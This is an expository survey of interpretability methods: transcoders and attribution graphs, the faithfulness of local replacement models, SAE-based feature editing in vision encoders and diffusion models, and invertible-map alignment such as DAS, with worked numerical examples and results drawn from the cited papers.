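Suppose a researcher wants to know how a feature before a feed-forward layer affects a feature after it. The effect passes through a large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the answer changes from input to input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), got around this by training a transcoder to do the layer's work. Its encoder and decoder have the same form as an autoencoder's, but training minimizes

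‖MLP(x) − D(z)‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where x is the layer's input, z holds the features encoded from it, and MLP(x) is the real layer's output. An autoencoder would have to match its own input instead.

With transcoders at two layers, the direct effect of feature i in the earlier one on feature j in the later one, at the same token, is

zᵢ (dᵢ · rⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction that feature i writes and rⱼ is the direction that feature j reads. Only zᵢ depends on the input. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection between the two features in general.

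Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced one feed-forward layer at a time and measured the rise in prediction loss, as in a splice experiment with autoencoders. Errors therefore could not build up across replaced layers. For a given number of active features, transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders, although the researchers tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. In a blind comparison, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

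### A transcoder that writes to many layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of a model's feed-forward layers at once. Separate transcoders for each layer often contain many copies of the same feature, because models keep amplifying a piece of information as it passes from layer to layer. A cross-layer transcoder represents such a chain with one feature, which reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one:

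a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

The superscripts are layer numbers, not powers, and W_enc and W_dec are the encoder and decoder weights. x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the values of the features that read from it, and ŷ^ℓ is the prediction of the layer's real output y^ℓ. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimizes

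Σ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ^ℓ‖ · aᵢ^ℓ)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features. Wᵢ^ℓ concatenates feature i's decoder vectors for all layers. Because tanh levels off at 1, no active feature can add more than λ to the penalty.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

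Replacing every feed-forward output with the transcoder's prediction gives a full replacement model. Attention and normalization still run as usual. Errors compound from layer to layer, as they do when several autoencoders are used at once.

With the largest cross-layer transcoder, the 18-layer replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Smaller cross-layer transcoders and separate transcoders for each layer did worse. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which includes very predictable tokens on which the two models would presumably agree more often. But it is clearly too low to treat the replacement as the same model.

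### Adding the errors back for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore study individual prompts with a local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and save each feed-forward layer's error term at each token:

e^ℓ = y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ

They also save the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the normalization denominators, which the model divides activations by to control their scale. The local model uses all of these as constants and outputs ŷ^ℓ + e^ℓ at each layer.

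On this prompt, the local model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but it would do so with any transcoder, because the error term adds back whatever the transcoder misses. A transcoder with no features would predict zero, and its error term would be the layer's entire output.

The match can fail as soon as the input to a layer changes. Suppose a layer outputs 2 · ReLU(x − 1), but the transcoder has learned ReLU(x). On the saved prompt, x is 3, so the layer outputs 4 and the transcoder outputs 3. The error term is therefore 1.

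| x | Real layer | Transcoder | Transcoder plus saved error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (saved prompt) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If an edit to an earlier layer reduces x from 3 to 1, the real layer's output falls by 4, but the local model's falls by only 2. This is because the local model still adds an error term of 1, when the correct term at x = 1 is −1. The transcoder can also respond wrongly to a change where it has no error. In the middle row, at x = 2, its output matches the real layer's, but a small change in x changes the real layer's output twice as much as the transcoder's.

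Editing with an autoencoder while keeping its reconstruction error avoids this problem because the model's real layers process the edited activation, whereas a local replacement model no longer runs the real feed-forward layers.

### Error nodes without causes

The saved constants make the connections between features linear, which lets Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each edge's weight is the source's direct contribution to the target, and the weights of all edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold is applied.

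Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because a saved error term is a constant that changing a feature in the local model can't affect. In the original model, the error does have causes, since it is the difference between two functions of the layer's input. The graph can't trace those causes because it has no features for the part of the calculation that the transcoder got wrong. In the subject–verb agreement circuit, by contrast, error terms at one layer could affect those at the next, because the model's own layers ran between the autoencoders.

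Error nodes can account for a large part of a graph. For a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the other 39% started at error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% traced back to the tokens. In another example, a user used scrambled capital letters to ask Haiku for malware, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not tell what had activated the refusal features.

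Fixing the attention patterns also leaves some causes out of the graph. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked which year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature that responds to text after "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on the attention patterns, which the graph treats as given.

### How well the local model predicts an intervention

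Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model mechanistically faithful to the extent that it responds to changes as the original does. They first compared attribution graphs with interventions in the original model, removing each feature in turn on 20 prompts. A feature's total influence on the output in the graph, including indirect paths, predicted the resulting KL divergence better than its direct edges alone or its activation did. For pairs of features, the influence of one on the other in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

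A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so removing it by subtracting its contribution at each layer as the model runs could count the same effect twice, because the change at one layer may already have caused part of the change at the next. To avoid this, researchers calculated the altered feed-forward outputs for three consecutive layers in advance, held them fixed, and let the model run normally from there, except that attention patterns stayed the same. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost bound to match the graph, so the test mainly shows whether effects that pass through other features also match.

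They then compared the whole local replacement model with the original. Both models used the attention patterns of the unaltered run, and the local model included the saved error terms, so the two agreed perfectly before any intervention. The researchers altered the activation at a single token in three ways:

- changing a feature at an earlier layer
- adding the direction that a feature's encoder reads
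- adding a random direction

At each later layer, they subtracted the activations of the unaltered run from those of the altered run to get a vector of changes for each model, then measured how closely the two vectors matched.

They consider changing an earlier feature the most realistic of the three kinds of change. The model may not be very sensitive to random directions, while the replacement is most sensitive to encoder directions. When they changed features at layer 5, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4 one layer later. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are about 37 degrees apart and have a normalized squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so an error in direction alone could account for both figures. For other layers and kinds of change, the cosine similarity after one layer was mostly between 0.6 and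 0.8.

The local model's predictions matched the original model much less well at layers farther from the edit. The predicted direction became less accurate gradually, while the predicted size could become extremely inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization denominators are the cause. If an edit doubles an activation's length, the original model divides by a number about twice as large, which cancels much of the increase, but the local model keeps dividing by the old number.

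Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error, but they predicted the direction of changes slightly worse and the size considerably worse. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders had lower squared error after one layer, but in the largest ones this error grew slightly faster after several layers.

These results look worse than the paper's case studies, in which interventions usually had the expected effects, but the case studies were easier tests. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed several related features at once, checked only whether the effects went in the right direction, and reported the layer range that gave the largest effect. They also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. The local model therefore seems useful for predicting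 an edit's rough effect over the next few layers, but not its exact effect on the output.

### Replacement models in 2026

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied the same approach to FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image by removing noise in four steps. They trained 32 transcoders, two for each of the model's first 16 blocks, because each of those blocks has one feed-forward layer for the image and another for the prompt. They left the other 41 blocks unchanged.

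With all 32 transcoders in place and no error terms, the model generated images for 512 prompts. Its final latents, the numbers that it decodes into an image, had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original model's. In the ten examples shown, the layout, objects and style mostly stayed the same, while textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

Mazur and colleagues also built local versions with saved error terms, attention patterns and normalization denominators. The average similarity was 0.985 when they replaced the first denoising step and 1.000, after rounding, when they replaced the last. The first figure is lower because the three later steps can amplify tiny rounding differences. The gap between 0.78 and 0.985 reflects more than the error terms, because the full replacement ran at all four steps and each local version ran at only one.

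Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, which uses transcoders to study how Qwen3 models handle the notes an AI agent keeps between conversations. On 150 prompts per model, the replacement model's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time for the models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters (two disagreements each) and 97.3% of the time for those with 4 and 8 billion (four each).

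| Model | Error terms added | Tested on | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, full replacement | No | Text that the original predicted correctly with under 80% confidence | Same top token on 50% |
| 18-layer model, local replacement | Yes | The prompt that supplied the errors | Exact |
| FLUX.1[schnell], full replacement | No | 512 image prompts | Cosine similarity 0.78 |
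| FLUX.1[schnell], local replacement | Yes | 512 image prompts, one step at a time | Cosine similarity 0.985 to 1.000 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Not stated | 150 prompts about an agent's notes | Same top token on 98.7% |

The 98.7% is not evidence that transcoders have improved since the 50% result. Mao and colleagues don't state whether their replacement models included error terms in this test. The local models they used to trace circuits did, and adding saved errors makes near-perfect agreement automatic. Their prompts were also very different from those behind the 50% result. Each ended partway through a fixed format, and in one of the three tasks the next word had to be one of four commands: add, update, delete or none.

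The paper reports no features in the smallest model that mattered for extracting facts or for answering questions from the notes, and it cites the 98.7% figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. The figure can't rule that out if the test included error terms, because those terms could contain the relevant computation.

### The right output by the wrong route

Even a transcoder with no error can misrepresent how a model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has a neuron for each way in which a pair can differ:

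n₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), n₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1)

n₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), n₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them:

output = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ − 1)

If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then n₁ and n₃ are 1 and the output is 1. If only one pair differs, the output is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features were active on any of them. Its first-layer features wrote the second layer's output directly, which is possible because a single step can recognize each successful combination. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 for the combination above and 0 for every other input. Four such features are enough to produce the correct output for all inputs.

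An attribution graph based on this transcoder would show the inputs leading straight to the output. If a researcher deletes n₁ between the two layers, the real network's output falls from 1 to 0, because the second layer depends on n₁. The transcoder predicts that the output stays at 1, and this mistake can't be detected from the error terms, which are all zero. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained on the same network, recovered the second step.

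The training penalty favors the shortcut because it depends on the length of everything a feature writes, joined into one vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 at each of two layers has a total length of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features that each write a vector of length 1 have a total of 2. The tanh further reduces the added penalty for features that are already strongly active. So once a first-layer feature is active, using it to write a later layer's output adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature there.

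Something similar may happen in real language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had about the same number in every layer. The researchers also studied how Gemma-2-2B predicts the word "sell" in the MIT License, a software license. In the cross-layer graph, the model appeared to have simply memorized the text. The graph from separate transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing those features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented license that the model can't have memorized.

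This suggests that the verb features affect the model's predictions and that the cross-layer transcoder missed them. But nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, and separate transcoders can also show intermediate steps that the model doesn't use. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the risk of missing steps in their own work. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders showed a long chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced the repeated Copenhagen features to a few in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it would be wrong if the original model relies on the chain.

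One proposed remedy is to penalize what a feature writes at each layer separately, so that writing to two layers adds the same penalty as using two features. A researcher who informally tried this on Qwen3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

### Predictions that held in the original model

The best argument for transcoders is that they have led researchers to mechanisms the researchers could then confirm in the original model. When Haiku calculates 36 + 59, the attribution graph shows one path that works out the last digit and another that estimates the size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. This disrupted the last-digit path and left the other mostly intact. Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But reversing the features for a number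 ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, so the graph correctly showed the separate paths but did not predict the exact answers.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether the word a model plans to write affects its choice of article before that word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters continues with "an", which suits "accountant". In the graph, features for "accountant" activated features that promote the right article. The researchers tested this link with error-keeping edits to the output of the real feed-forward layer, so the transcoder determined only the change. Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had been wrong, while multiplying random features did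 not help.

The edits had much weaker effects when all other features were held fixed, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. This supports the graph, in which the planning features work partly through other features. The evidence is limited to "an", since the same edits had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a".

Mazur and colleagues used attribution graphs to help choose which features to edit in FLUX. The model often draws a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. Across eight such prompts, it produced the requested color in 36.2% of images. Suppressing a feature for red raised this to 56.2%, and also suppressing three features that they identified from the graph as sources of the red raised it to 82.1%. Replacing those three with features that were simply often active together with the red one gave 76.7%, a difference that was not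 statistically significant.

The graph's features seemed to cause less collateral damage, destroying the object in 13.8% of images instead of 21.7%. One person rated the images without knowing which edit had produced them. When a vision-language model rated the same images, the gap was only 2.5 points, which was not significant.

In these edits, the transcoder computed the output of the layer that contained the feature, and the resulting images were compared with those from the unmodified model. The transcoder's reconstruction error could therefore also have changed the images. A control from another experiment suggests that the error made little visible difference. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed two features that the graph had ranked as unimportant, with the transcoder running in the same way, all 85 images stayed the same.

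## Decoding edited vision features into an image and encoding it again

The edits to FLUX were easy to inspect because the model's output is an image. A vision encoder turns an image into activations, so an edit to its features normally produces nothing that a person can look at. Researchers can train a decoder to turn the edited activations back into an image, then encode that image and measure whether the edited feature has changed. This round-trip check is harder to pass than encoding an edited activation again, because the change has to be preserved in the decoded image.

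### Accurate codes and editable codes

Researchers had already met a version of this problem when editing photographs. StyleGAN, an image generator, turns a vector of 512 numbers, called a style code, into a realistic image. Moving the code in certain directions changes things like a person's age or pose. To edit a real photograph this way, a researcher first needs a code that makes StyleGAN reproduce it, but many photographs have no such code.

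StyleGAN can reproduce photographs much more accurately if each of its layers gets a separate code and the codes can take values that never occurred in training. But edits to such codes tend to look worse. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) measured this trade-off with two encoders in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*. They trained both to reproduce photographs, but only the second to also keep its codes close to those StyleGAN had used in training.

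On faces, the accurate encoder had an LPIPS of 0.17 and the editable one had 0.23. LPIPS measures how different two images look and is 0 for identical images. Yet when 87 people compared edited faces, they found the editable encoder's version more realistic 85.67% of the time. They judged only realism, so the comparison doesn't show how well the edits preserved a person's identity.

Tov and colleagues also used an early round-trip test. They encoded a photograph, edited the code, generated an image, encoded that image and reversed the edit. With a perfect encoder, the final code would match the original. On faces, the average distance between the two codes was 54.67 for the accurate encoder and 22.32 for the editable one. Scale may explain part of the gap, because the accurate encoder's codes varied 16 times as much from layer to layer.

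Fitting a code to one photograph at a time has a similar drawback. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) reports that more fitting steps make the copy more accurate but harder to edit, possibly because the code overfits.

### An encoder, an autoencoder and an image decoder

Gu and colleagues combined three networks. The vision encoder, usually DINOv3, divides a 256-by-256-pixel image into 256 patches and computes 1,024 activations for each. An SAE with 16,384 features takes as input the activations from just before the encoder's last layer. The image decoder, RAEv2, turns the encoder's final patch activations into an image. Its developers trained it to rebuild images while leaving the vision encoder unchanged.

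This setup has two sources of reconstruction error, the SAE and the image decoder. Gu and colleagues keep the SAE's error term, but the decoder still makes mistakes. According to *RAE-AR* (2026), decoders of this kind reproduce most structure, texture and color, but usually reproduce detail less faithfully than standard image autoencoders. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that RAEv2 is competitive with several widely used standard autoencoders. Gu and colleagues compare an edited image with the decoder's unedited reconstruction, rather than with the photograph, to avoid counting the decoder's ordinary mistakes as effects of the edit.

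They first edited individual patch features, multiplying a feature's value by between 0 and 4 in the patches where it was most active. They ran the last layer and the image decoder, then encoded the resulting image from scratch. The feature moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of these edits, compared with about half if the movement were random.

### Gradient directions and feature directions

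The results were better for image-level features, which moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of edits. These features come from a second SAE trained on the class token, the vision encoder's single-vector summary of the whole image. The image decoder accepts only patch activations, so Gu and colleagues had to change an image-level feature indirectly, by editing the patches it depends on.

Dense steering moves each patch p along the target feature's gradient gₚ, the direction that raises the feature fastest. The alternative builds a direction out of K patch features. If feature k has decoder direction wₖ and value zₚₖ at patch p, its influence on the target is

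qₚₖ = gₚ · wₖ

The method keeps the K features with the largest total of |zₚₖ qₚₖ| over the patches, so it favors features that are both influential and present in the image. It then moves each patch along

vₚ = Σ qₚₖ wₖ

Both methods edit the same patches, and Gu and colleagues scale both edits to the same total length. The table shows the results for edits 1% and 3% as long as the patch activations.

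| Edit size | Direction | Change in final patch activations | Target change inside the encoder | Target change after the round trip | Mean squared error in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Gradient | 4,163.9 | 180.9 | 28.7 | 0.0046 |
| 1% | 8 features | 419.3 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 0.000023 |
| 1% | 256 features | 441.5 | 50.7 | 12.6 | 0.000039 |
| 3% | Gradient | 16,024.6 | 342.5 | −18.5 | 0.055 |
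| 3% | 8 features | 1,448.0 | 30.3 | 13.7 | 0.00020 |
| 3% | 256 features | 1,575.9 | 99.8 | 33.9 | 0.00033 |

Inside the encoder, the gradient edit changed the target more than three times as much as editing 256 features did. At the smaller size, only 16% of that change remained after decoding and re-encoding. At the larger size, the gradient edit was supposed to raise the target but left it lower than in the unedited reconstruction.

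Edits along feature directions also lost most of their effect. With 256 features, 25% of the internal change remained at the smaller size and 34% at the larger. At 1%, the gradient had the larger final effect. A better comparison is between edits with similar final effects, such as the gradient at 1% (28.7) and 256 features at 3% (33.9). In that comparison, the features moved the target slightly further with about a fourteenth of the gradient's squared error in the image.

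This result depended on which SAE features were chosen. When Gu and colleagues chose 128 features by influence alone, 96% of them were inactive in the edited patches. These edits reached their limit at lower strengths and were less selective, meaning they changed other image-level features more relative to the target. The edits seem to work best when they adjust something the image already contains.

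### Where a change can get lost

A round trip may fail because no image produces the edited activations. An image of this size has 196,608 numbers (256 × 256 pixels with three colors each), but its patch activations have 262,144. Real images can therefore produce only a small subset of the possible activations, and most edits lead outside it. This is the pre-image problem from kernel methods. The decoder still produces an image, but that image's activations differ from the edited ones.

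This is probably what happened to the stronger gradient edits. At the smaller size, the encoder's last layer made the gradient edit about 30 times longer and the edit with 256 features about three times longer. At the larger size, the images visibly collapsed. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) also found that decoders of this kind are highly sensitive to directions that lead away from real activations.

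The edit may also have little effect on the decoder's output. The decoder is trained to rebuild images, so it can discard any part of an activation that makes no difference to the pixels. The image would then hardly change, and the second encoding would correctly show that the feature hadn't moved. The very low image errors for feature directions would fit this explanation, but also a successful edit to a small detail, such as the color of a few feathers.

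Finally, the image may show the intended change without the encoder's features reflecting it. Decoded images can contain artifacts that photographs don't, and these could affect the encoder's output. Comparing the edited image with an unedited reconstruction corrects for artifacts that both share, but not for those the edit creates.

Gu and colleagues report no experiment that separates these causes, and their measurements of patch activations and image error are only weak evidence of which one is responsible. A useful control would be to decode and re-encode two unedited photographs that differ in the target feature. If the difference survives, the decoder and the second encoding can handle that property, so the edit is the likely problem. If it disappears, people could check whether the property is still visible in the decoded images.

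Even when the round trip succeeds, the decoder may have drawn something that the encoder counts as the feature but a person wouldn't. Gu and colleagues tested this for patch features in a partly independent way. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, examples of images with high and low values of a feature and asked it which of two similar photographs had the higher value. Adding edited reconstructions to the examples improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and encoder, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The largest gain was from 73.0% to 74.8%. The edited images therefore contain information about what a feature represents, but they add little to what ordinary examples provide.

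### Edits inside a diffusion model

Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, turn the edited activations into an image themselves, so they don't need a separate decoder. But an SAE's reconstruction error can still change that image. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues measured this in *One-Step is Enough* (2024), using SDXL Turbo, a model that can generate an image in one step. They replaced what one block of layers adds to the activations with an unedited SAE reconstruction, and compared the resulting image with the original. The table shows the results for SAEs with 5,120 features, 20 of them active at a time.

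| Block | Variance unexplained | Change in the image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 21.2% | 0.219 |
| up.0.1 | 25.8% | 0.110 |
| up.0.0 | 29.4% | 0.130 |
| mid.0 | 33.5% | 0.133 |

The block with the most accurate reconstruction had the largest effect on the image. Surkov and colleagues suspect that this block determines the overall composition, which would explain why small errors there matter. They considered the changes to the image minor, but still added feature directions to the original activations so that reconstruction error could not affect their edits.

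Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used SAE edits to stop Stable Diffusion from drawing particular styles and objects. They kept the error term, as their SAEs left 18% to 20% of the variance unexplained. (Their pseudocode instead adds back the difference between the original and edited feature values. This is probably a misprint, because that difference has 20,480 coordinates and an activation has only 1,280.) At each denoising step, they looked for features that were much more active for the unwanted concept than for others. Removing a style took one feature, and removing an object took about two on average. Wherever such a feature was more active than usual, they multiplied its value by a negative number.

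They then used classifiers to check which styles and objects the images contained.

| Removed concept | Images where the classifier no longer found it | Other concepts of the same kind still recognized | Concepts of the other kind still recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 96.76% | 98.70% | 98.10% |
| Object | 84.23% | 90.05% | 76.78% |

Removing a style worked very well, but removing an object often spoiled the style of the image. SalUn, a method that retrains part of the model, preserved the style in 99.59% of images when it removed objects. Cywiński and Deja kept the error term in both cases, so the damage probably came from the edits themselves. Their multipliers for objects reached −30, compared with −1 for styles.

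These tests also depend on an image-recognition network, which can make mistakes. Cywiński and Deja searched for prompts to bring a removed object back, and the classifier often counted them as successful. But a separate score for how well the image matched the object's name barely rose, from 0.2329 to 0.2403. They explain that the classifier must always output some object label, so its output is nearly random when the image contains no object.

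The model can also actually draw a deleted object again elsewhere in the image. Surkov and colleagues tested nine kinds of edit, and SAE features did better than individual neurons or ordinary steering in all but object deletion. The deleted object often reappeared, which was possible because the prompt still included it and the edit covered only its original location.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended these edits to diffusion transformers in *D-Scope*. They add a single decoder direction to the original activations in one region, for example to turn a dress red, which keeps the error term. In the best configuration, the edited region moved toward the requested description 86% as much as it did with a dense direction calculated from the model's activations for the original and a target image. They counted only the strength that worked best in each case, so ordinary use would probably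 give worse results. They also found that some SAEs reconstructed activations accurately but had few features that fired on enough images to be useful for editing.

Dense directions are therefore not always worse than SAE features. The dense direction Xu and colleagues used leads toward activations the model produced for a real image, while the gradient in Gu and colleagues' experiment can lead to activations that no image would produce.

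## Editing through maps that have an exact inverse

When a map has an exact inverse, encoding an activation and then decoding it returns the same activation, apart from rounding. The error term and the splice cost are then zero, and the replacement edit and the error-keeping edit are identical. Every edit also passes the round-trip check, because encoding a decoded point always returns that point. An edit can still change the wrong thing, leave part of its target unchanged, or produce an activation that the model never computes.

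### Swapping rotated coordinates

The simplest such map is a rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, used rotations to test whether a network works like a simple algorithm. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. It rotates both activations, copies some of the source's rotated coordinates into the base, and rotates back:

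h′ = Rᵀ[(I − M)R h_base + M R h_source] = h_base + RᵀMR(h_source − h_base)

R is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), so its transpose Rᵀ is its exact inverse. M selects the coordinates to copy. If the algorithm correctly describes the network, copying them should change the network's output the way the algorithm's output would change if one of its variables took the source's value.

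Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two neurons that decides whether two statements are both true. Each input is 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The answer is "both true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. Suppose only the second statement is true in the base, and both are true in the source. Copying the first statement's truth value from the source should change the answer to "both true".

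| | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (false, true) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| Source (true, true) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| Base with the source's first neuron | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 |
| Base with the source's first rotated coordinate | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Copying the first neuron fails because each neuron mixes the two statements. Rotating by −20 degrees separates them again, so the base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives the right answer.

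Because the rotation in a real network isn't known in advance, DAS learns one by gradient descent, leaving the network's weights fixed. It scores the rotation by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). In the first layer, DAS reached 100% for an algorithm that checks each pair separately, while the best result from a search over groups of neurons was 60%. By the third layer, DAS accuracy had fallen to about 50%, which is chance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and also learned how many rotated coordinates to swap.

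A perfect score does not show what the swapped coordinates represent. In BERT, DAS reached 100% for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second rotation split the same coordinates into separate representations of the two words, with 97% to 98% accuracy. BERT had apparently stored both words there, but may not have computed whether one entails the other.

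### Nonlinear maps with an exact inverse

A rotation can only isolate information that lies along straight directions. More flexible invertible maps are usually built from coupling layers, which split the activation into two halves, a and b, and change only one of them:

a′ = a, b′ = b · exp(s(a)) + t(a)

The functions s and t can be arbitrary neural networks. They don't need inverses themselves, because a is still available and the inverse can simply compute them again:

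a = a′, b = (b′ − t(a′)) · exp(−s(a′))

The next layer changes the other half, and stacking several layers gives a very flexible map. Reversible residual networks use the same idea without the scaling factor.

Suppose s is zero and t(a) = −a², so that b′ = b − a². The activation (2, 5) becomes (2, 1). Changing the first coordinate to 3 gives (3, 1), which decodes to (3, 10). This edit moves the activation along the curve b = a² + 1. Changing the first coordinate of the original activation to 3 would have given (3, 5), which is off the curve. Every edited point has exactly one pre-image, unlike in the kernel spaces used to edit word vectors.

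A normalizing flow is an invertible map T, often a stack of coupling layers, trained to make real data look like samples from a standard normal distribution. Training minimizes

½‖T(x)‖² − log|det J(x)|

where the determinant of J, the matrix of T's derivatives, measures how much T stretches or compresses space near x. Without the second term, the map could minimize the loss by squashing everything toward zero.

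Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2023), in *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks*, used a flow to control sentences such as "animals require oxygen for survival". They trained the flow on sentence vectors from a frozen autoencoder with a BERT encoder and a GPT-2 decoder. In one version, they also trained it to place sentences with the same word in the same role closer together, such as those in which an animal performs the action.

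With the grouping, three kinds of classifier identified who or what performed the action more accurately in the flow's space than in the space of Optimus, an earlier sentence autoencoder. Without the grouping, only two of the three did. Zhang's later thesis, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), presents sentences generated along paths between two other sentences as evidence that grouping also makes control more localized.

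The flow can't have added information about the sentences, so the better scores mean it put existing information in a form that simple classifiers could use. The flow's exact inverse doesn't make the whole procedure exact, because the autoencoder around the flow can still lose part of the sentence.

### A flexible map can fit almost any algorithm

The main objection to nonlinear maps is that they can succeed regardless of how the network works. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some invertible map will perfectly align any algorithm with any network, under five assumptions:

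- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables, with at least one left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values that inputs or earlier swaps can produce, which is what DAS tests in practice.

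The two-statement network illustrates the proof. Suppose the algorithm first stores the truth of the first statement in a variable v. A sufficiently flexible map can encode each activation as v plus a second number that identifies the entire input. Copying v from the source (true, true) into the base (false, true) gives a code in which v is true but the second number still identifies the input (false, true). No input produces this code, so the map's inverse can send it to any unused activation for which the network answers "both true". The swap then gives the algorithm's answer even if the network never represents the first statement separately, because the map computes v and determines where the new code is sent.

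Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training finds such maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations again did much worse in deeper layers, but reversible networks scored close to 100% in every layer. The earlier decline therefore showed only that rotations couldn't isolate the information. With a randomly initialized network, which had learned nothing about the task, the most flexible map still scored above 80%. The one exception was an algorithm that copies the first object, for which every kind of map stayed near 50%. The researchers attribute this to their reversible network being too small.

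They found the same problem in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In each test sentence, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Only the two largest models learned to do this, yet reversible networks aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a reversible network with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training. The score for linear maps rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

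Random models don't solve the task, so these results go beyond what the theorem guarantees. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training data. Testing on new names is a useful control, because a map that captures a mechanism in the model should keep working when the names change.

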